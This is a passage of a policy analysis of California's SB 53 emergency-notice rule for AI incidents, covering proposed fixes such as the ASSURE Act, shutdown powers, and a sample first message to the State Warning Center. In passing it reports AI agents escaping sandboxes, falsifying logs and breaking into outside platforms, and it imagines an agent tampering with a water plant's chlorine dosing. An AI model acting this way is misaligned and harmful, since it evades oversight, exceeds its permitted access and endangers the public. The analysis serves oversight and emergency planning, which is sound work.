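After the shooting, the FBI added supervision of how its tip line staff handled threats to life. But in a 2023 report on the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had not consistently followed their own procedures for processing tips and threats. That review covered several channels for tips, so its findings are not specific to the telephone line.

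None of this shows how often the tip line fails. It receives well over a million calls and online messages a year, and the public hears about the few that go badly wrong. The January call may also have seemed less decisive among thousands of others than it does in hindsight. If agents had visited Cruz, they might have found no crime to charge him with, and Florida had no law then that let police ask a court to remove a dangerous person's guns.

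An AI company's notice should be easier to take seriously than a call from a worried acquaintance, because the company is known, has records to support its warning, and is legally required to give it. But the woman described a kind of danger that every call-taker understands, and an engineer reporting that a model has falsified its logs would have to explain more. There is no public record of how any agency has handled an urgent notice under SB 53, so nobody can yet say which difference would matter more.

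### The criticism that SB 53 has no emergency response

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the law a good first step for transparency but objects that it lacks "any emergency response mechanism". ARI writes that if a developer finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require the developer to reduce that risk. The group wants any federal law to let government experts plan for such an emergency and give them the legal authority to respond.

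SB 53 does require the 24-hour notice, which ARI doesn't mention separately. But the notice only alerts an agency that it may need to respond. The law gives that agency no new powers, money or staff, and doesn't require anyone to plan or rehearse a response.

ARI's complaint about reducing risk needs a qualification, because a large developer can face a penalty if it breaks the commitments in its own framework. ARI accepts this, but points out that a company can promise very little or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of the framework. The penalty would in any case come long after the emergency.

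The usual reply is that SB 53 was not meant to be an emergency law. Snow told the hearing that it "boosts transparency rather than limiting AI development". After Newsom's veto of SB 1047, lawmakers had reason to leave out any shutdown requirement. California already has police, health officers and an Emergency Services Act, so a law about AI doesn't have to create them. ARI's argument is stronger against a federal copy of SB 53 than against the original, because Congress would be starting from a different position.

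The reply is only partly convincing, because lawmakers did have a response in mind. The Legislature listed an effective government response among the purposes of incident reports, and a State Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that it expected severe events to be "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". California's emergency system can deal with poisoned water, an outbreak or an armed man, whether or not AI helped to cause them. It has no comparable way to deal with a model that is still running and that its developer can't or won't stop, and SB 53 did not create one.

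## What changes would make the notice more useful?

The 24-hour notice has three main weaknesses. The duty usually starts only after someone is hurt, the law names no recipient, and whoever gets the notice may have no power over the model. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the Governor, a state agency, lawmakers and outside researchers have suggested changes. Most would start the duty earlier or give the state more power, but few would specify whom a developer should notify.

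| Proposal | Late trigger | Unnamed recipient | Recipient's ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's executive order, September 2026 | Advice requested on counting more loss-of-control incidents | Not covered | Advice requested on a "kill switch" |
| Government Operations Agency report, November 2026 | Wider incident reporting | None named in the Governor's list of recommendations | State power to order an emergency shutdown |
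| Carnegie Endowment report, November 2026 | More information on serious incidents | Early decisions on triage | Stronger outside assessment of models |
| LawAI commentary, July 2026 | Reports before harm | Sharing with bodies that can act | Powers to investigate and make rules |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1), December 2026 | The summer's loss-of-control incidents would count | Still "an authority" | Emergency orders from Cal OES |

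### The Governor's order and the agency's report

In September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He told the agency to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of a critical safety incident, so that it would cover the break-ins that large developers had recently disclosed. The agency also had to consider outside auditors inside the laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Newsom did not ask it to consider who should receive urgent notices.

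Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had vetoed the kill switch two years earlier as part of SB 1047. In the order, a kill switch means a technical way to stop a model, which an independent organization would test on an ongoing basis. The testing matters because OpenAI's sandboxes were also supposed to contain its agents. But it may not start soon, because the agency has until 1 May 2027 to set criteria for the testing organizations.

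The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, the agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. It recommended wider incident reporting, "verified risk-containment protocols" that companies could use to shut down their own models, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor's list of recommendations gives no deadline or recipient for the wider reports.

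According to *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026), the state could use the shutdown power only if an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer was unable or unwilling to contain it. An order would be most useful against an unwilling developer. If the developer had lost the ability to stop the model, ordering it to do so would achieve little, and the state would need to direct someone else, such as the company running the data center.

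These conditions overlap with those for an urgent notice, since both require imminent danger. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer giving notice to say whether it can stop the model, so officials with a new shutdown power would still have to find that out before using that power.

On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

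### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would rewrite much of SB 53. The fullest account of its reporting rules is her office's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have 24 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident to the government. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have one hour to report it to "an authority".

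The bill would also extend the definition to the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. No one is known to have been injured in them, so the new definition couldn't require an injury, at least for incidents of that kind. A developer whose agent was tampering with a water plant might then have to warn someone before anybody drank the water. Extending the definition would do more to fix the late trigger than shortening the deadline.

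It is less clear how the notice would apply to stolen model weights, or to a model that helped someone make a pathogen. Bauer-Kahan's office mentions neither in its summary. Expanding only the coverage of loss of control would leave out the pathogen case.

The one-hour limit would help most against attacks on computer networks. At the pace of the Hugging Face break-in, agents would take about 170 hacking actions in an hour. But the shorter deadline would make the unnamed recipient a bigger problem, because a developer could use up the whole hour looking for the right telephone number.

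One change would give Cal OES the power to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. The power to demand information might be useful sooner, because officials will often need answers before they know what to order. It would also close a gap in SB 53, which lets a developer give an urgent notice and then decline to answer questions.

The two deadlines differ, though, so a developer could call a police department within the hour but take the full 24 hours to report to the state. Cal OES, the one agency able to issue an emergency order, might then hear of the danger 23 hours after the police did. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the developer to tell Cal OES within the hour as well.

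Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of AB 1, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor of the bill and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. He strongly endorses the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical issues. He notes that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's, so more developers would have to report. The bill also has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could employ the specialists a duty officer would want to call at night, if lawmakers funded the positions.

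On the same day, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research. It mainly aims to slow AI development, so it has less to do with emergency notices.

AB 1 is unlikely to reach Newsom before Becerra takes office on 4 January, because under California's constitution neither house can normally act on a bill until 30 days after its introduction unless three-quarters of the members agree. If the Legislature passed AB 1 in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it would take effect on 1 January 2028. Until then, developers and agencies will probably have to work with the notice as it is.

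### What the researchers propose

Arnold and Llerena's commentary for LawAI addresses the late trigger most directly. They would make the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, reportable even if nobody is harmed. They would not require deception or loss of control for a report, because both are hard to prove. They would also have developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or hacking abilities, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

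One proposed general test for what to report is whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. That test suits reports meant for learning, but it would work poorly for an urgent notice because an engineer in the middle of an emergency can't easily guess what would surprise an official. It is easier to judge whether someone is about to get hurt. A law could keep that question for the urgent notice and use the broader test for ordinary reports.

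Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow authority to adjust the reporting rules as people learn which events matter. They accept that fast reporting can interfere with efforts to stop an incident, and suggest that in such cases the law could require only a simple notice at first, with a thorough report after the developer has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it. SB 53 already allows something similar, but it doesn't set minimum contents for the first notice or require updates.

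They also argue that a report is of little use if it stays inside an agency with limited authority. They propose that states share reports with people who can assess and act on them, and that the government be allowed to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. If an attack exploits a software flaw, the next victims may need the warning more than the police do. The same principle would support letting Cal OES send reports to local agencies, which SB 53 doesn't expressly permit.

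In the Carnegie Endowment's report, Ziosi and the other contributors focus mainly on evidence for later policy, but they expect many governments to want a report whenever a model causes serious harm within their borders. They think how California triages reports will affect how it manages risks for years. For an urgent notice, the main triage questions are whether anyone reads filings at night and which words in a filing would prompt that person to make a phone call.

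Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES, the agency that would have to decide this. Mark Ghilarducci, a former head of the agency, advised on the report.

### Improvements that could start now

Cal OES could publish a telephone number and a suggested first message without waiting for the Legislature, as long as using them was voluntary. Developers could also start sending Cal OES a copy of every urgent notice, though this should never delay the call itself. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* already offers a confidential way to submit incident reports, so developers could send the copy through that portal. If the portal also had fields for whom the developer had warned and when, the state would learn how the 24-hour duty was working.

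The State Warning Center is the obvious place for a single phone number. It is the official State Warning Point, according to the California State Senate, and it already does similar work for chemical spills. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an average of 10,000 spill reports a year lead to more than 395,000 notifications to federal, state and local agencies, or about 40 per report. A developer that didn't know which county its AI agent was attacking could make one call, and staff who do this work every day would notify the relevant agencies.

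California shouldn't copy the spill system exactly. Notice of a chlorine leak can go to 40 agencies with little harm, but telling that many how someone got a model to help with a pathogen could spread dangerous information. The Warning Center would need to choose recipients for each AI incident, probably with help from Cal-CSIC. A developer that knows the address where the danger is should still call local dispatchers first.

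The notice would be more useful if large developers and Cal OES exchanged emergency contacts in advance. Each developer could give Cal OES a number that reaches, at any hour, someone able to stop a model. Cal OES could give developers the direct lines of its duty staff and the main dispatch centers. Neither list has to be public, so a company would avoid the risk of making a precise promise in its published framework. Somebody would have to test the numbers regularly, because staff change jobs and numbers go out of date without anyone noticing.

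The best way to find such failures is a joint exercise. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a guide for corporate risk managers, recommends a discussion exercise followed, where feasible, by a live drill, and advises companies to keep the results, "including failures". An exercise for the urgent notice could begin with an unannounced call at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The organizers would record how long it took to reach a person, find someone who understood the problem, and get the warning to a responder at the right address. In the Parkland case, the FBI received the tip but failed to pass it on, and a drill that ended when somebody answered the phone would miss that kind of failure.

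None of this would preserve the evidence that investigators need later. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. The quickest way to stop an agent may be to wipe and rebuild the computers it was using, which can destroy the only record of what it did. A duty officer taking the call would need only a few seconds to ask the developer to save the activity logs.

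### A sample first message

The message below is an example, not an official form. In this invented emergency, an AI agent has changed the chemical dosing at a water plant, and the developer is calling the State Warning Center at 02:10 on a Sunday.

| Field | Example | Why the duty officer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Incident lead at the developer, with a direct number that someone will answer all night | To call back and ask questions |
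| People and place | Everyone supplied by the water plant at 100 River Road; number of people unknown | To find the right local agencies |
| Danger | Our AI agent raised the chlorine dose at about 01:30. The water could injure people within hours | To judge the urgency and choose specialists |
| Can anyone stop it? | We cut off the agent at 02:05. The dose is still wrong, and only plant staff can reset it | To know whether the harm is continuing |
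| Help needed | Reach the plant's operator and warn residents | To act before understanding the technology |
| Others told, and next update | We called the plant but got no answer. We have not called the county. Next update at 03:00 | To avoid gaps and repeated calls |

Someone could read this aloud in about a minute. It leaves out the name of the model, the legal definition of a critical safety incident and the reason the agent misbehaved, because the duty officer can find the plant's operator without them. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer in any field except the caller's number.

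For an outbreak, the developer would name the organism and any places where people might have been exposed to it. For stolen weights, it would list the known targets and the internet addresses the attackers were using. The officer should repeat the location back, give a name and a reference number, and say which agency will get the warning next. The developer would then know its notice had arrived, which SB 53 doesn't ensure.

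The field on stopping the danger would also help an official decide whether to use a shutdown power. In this example, a shutdown order would be pointless because the developer has already cut off the agent and the remaining danger is in the water.

### Would agencies get too many reports?

Wider rules would produce more reports, but the number seems manageable. The Governor's office counted "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even several hundred reports a year would be a small fraction of the spill reports the State Warning Center already receives. Few would need an urgent notice, because even with a wider definition of a critical safety incident, that notice would still require imminent danger to life.

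A one-hour deadline is more likely to cause false alarms because engineers would have less time to check what they were seeing. A company that could be fined for silence but not for a mistaken warning would also tend to call. False alarms are tolerable if the agency can sort calls quickly and the developer can withdraw a warning without penalty. But police officers who respond to several false alarms from the same company may take the next call less seriously, so the state should track how many warnings turn out to be justified.

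Cal OES could clarify the reporting rule by publishing ten short example cases, saying which would require an urgent notice, and revising them after each real incident. Vague definitions could otherwise cause trouble for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a comparison with the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

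### Distraction and secrecy

Reporting takes attention from people who are trying to stop the danger, which is a serious objection to requiring a long form. The objection is much weaker if the notice is a short call by somebody who is not fixing the system. A large developer can keep a person on duty to make that call. A small one might have only two engineers awake, and AB 1 would extend the requirement to more small developers by lowering the computing threshold. Small developers would benefit most from having one phone number to call and a ready-made message.

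Companies also worry about leaks. A first message rarely needs to include trade secrets, since responders can protect patients or shut a valve without seeing a model's weights or training methods. But the message may reveal an unrepaired software flaw, a customer's name or details about a weapon. Lawmakers could extend SB 53's exemption from public records requests to urgent notices sent anywhere in California. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules for the same reason, though they also see value in public scrutiny. Outside experts learned much about the Hugging Face break-in by discussing it openly, which permanent secrecy would have prevented.

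### Could officials misuse a shutdown power?

A shutdown order could do a lot of damage. Hospitals, utilities and emergency services may depend on the model being shut down, and a Governor might use the power to punish a company or to look decisive after a frightening news story. Bureau of AI objects that words such as "emergency" leave the decision to someone's judgment under pressure. It adds that an order is only a "paper control" if nobody can carry it out or nobody knows which other systems would fail.

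Lawmakers can limit these risks without giving up the power. They could require written reasons, confine each order to the dangerous use of a model where possible, make it expire after a few days, and give the company a hearing before a judge almost immediately. Officials should also have to ask which essential services use the model before they stop it, unless people would die because of the delay. Officials would still have some discretion, because nobody can list every emergency in advance and a rule precise enough to remove all judgment would probably fail to cover an unusual one.

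A shutdown power could also make companies slower to give notice, because executives who fear that notifying Cal OES will take a profitable model offline have a reason to decide that the danger isn't imminent. AB 1 would partly counter this by placing state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, which would make concealment harder. The law could also rule out a shutdown when the developer has already contained the danger, and treat a prompt, honest warning as a reason to reduce any penalty.

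### What a federal law would change

Federal lawmakers want a shutdown power too. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reported plans for one on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to Bureau of AI, the act would require incident reporting and give the federal government targeted authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would broaden incident reporting to cover critical infrastructure and deception by models, and would penalize companies for near misses.

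Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as a floor that lets states adopt stronger protections, and the FRONTIER Act would also set a federal floor for state AI laws. If those descriptions hold, neither proposal would displace California's 24-hour notice. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's framework as a floor too. Lawmakers could still amend either proposal before a vote, and a single sentence overriding state reporting rules would end the duty to give notice.

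Even if federal law set only a minimum standard, California could let a federal rule replace its own under subdivision (h) of section 22757.13, which CounselStack reproduces. If AB 1 passes and keeps this option, Cal OES should compare the federal emergency deadline with AB 1's one-hour deadline and check that whoever receives the federal notice would pass the warning to local responders.

There are good reasons to involve the federal government anyway. Arnold and Llerena expect it to take the lead when a model threatens national security. They add that the European Union's AI Act allows information to be shared confidentially with other countries, so federal officials could receive warnings from Europe that California would otherwise miss. The simplest arrangement for a developer in an emergency would be one message that both governments accept, with the State Warning Center and a federal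 duty officer on the same call.
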